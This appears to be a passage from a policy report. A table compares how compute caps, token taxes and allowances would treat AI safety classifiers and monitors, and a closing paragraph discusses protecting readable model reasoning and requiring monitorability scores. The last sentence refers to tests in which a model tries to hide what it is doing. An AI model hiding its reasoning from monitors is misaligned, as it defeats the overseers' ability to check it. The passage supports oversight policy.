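| Per-query cap meant to reduce danger | Exempt separate classifiers, and require results | Separate checks don't make the answer more capable |
| Per-query cap meant to save energy | Count everything, and require results | An exemption would let energy use rise |
| Speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s | None needed for ordinary services | The ceiling leaves ample room for checks |
| Yearly tradable allowances | Raise the assistance factor for good results | The company is rewarded for passing, not for using more computing |
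| Flat token tax | Tax only the tokens that final customers buy | This keeps the tax from doubling the price of small monitors |
| Tax on token value or revenue | Use a value-added design | It treats bought and built monitors alike |
| Electricity tax | Tax everything, and deal with harm separately | The tax on each check is too small for an exemption to matter |

Readable reasoning is the hardest thing to protect under a token cap. A company can't separate it from the answer, so an exemption would encourage companies to label other tokens as reasoning, and a required number of tokens would encourage them to pad it. A cap that counted FLOP would at least treat hidden reasoning more like written reasoning. Lawmakers could also require a minimum monitorability score. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this score should include tests in which the model tries to hide what it is doing.
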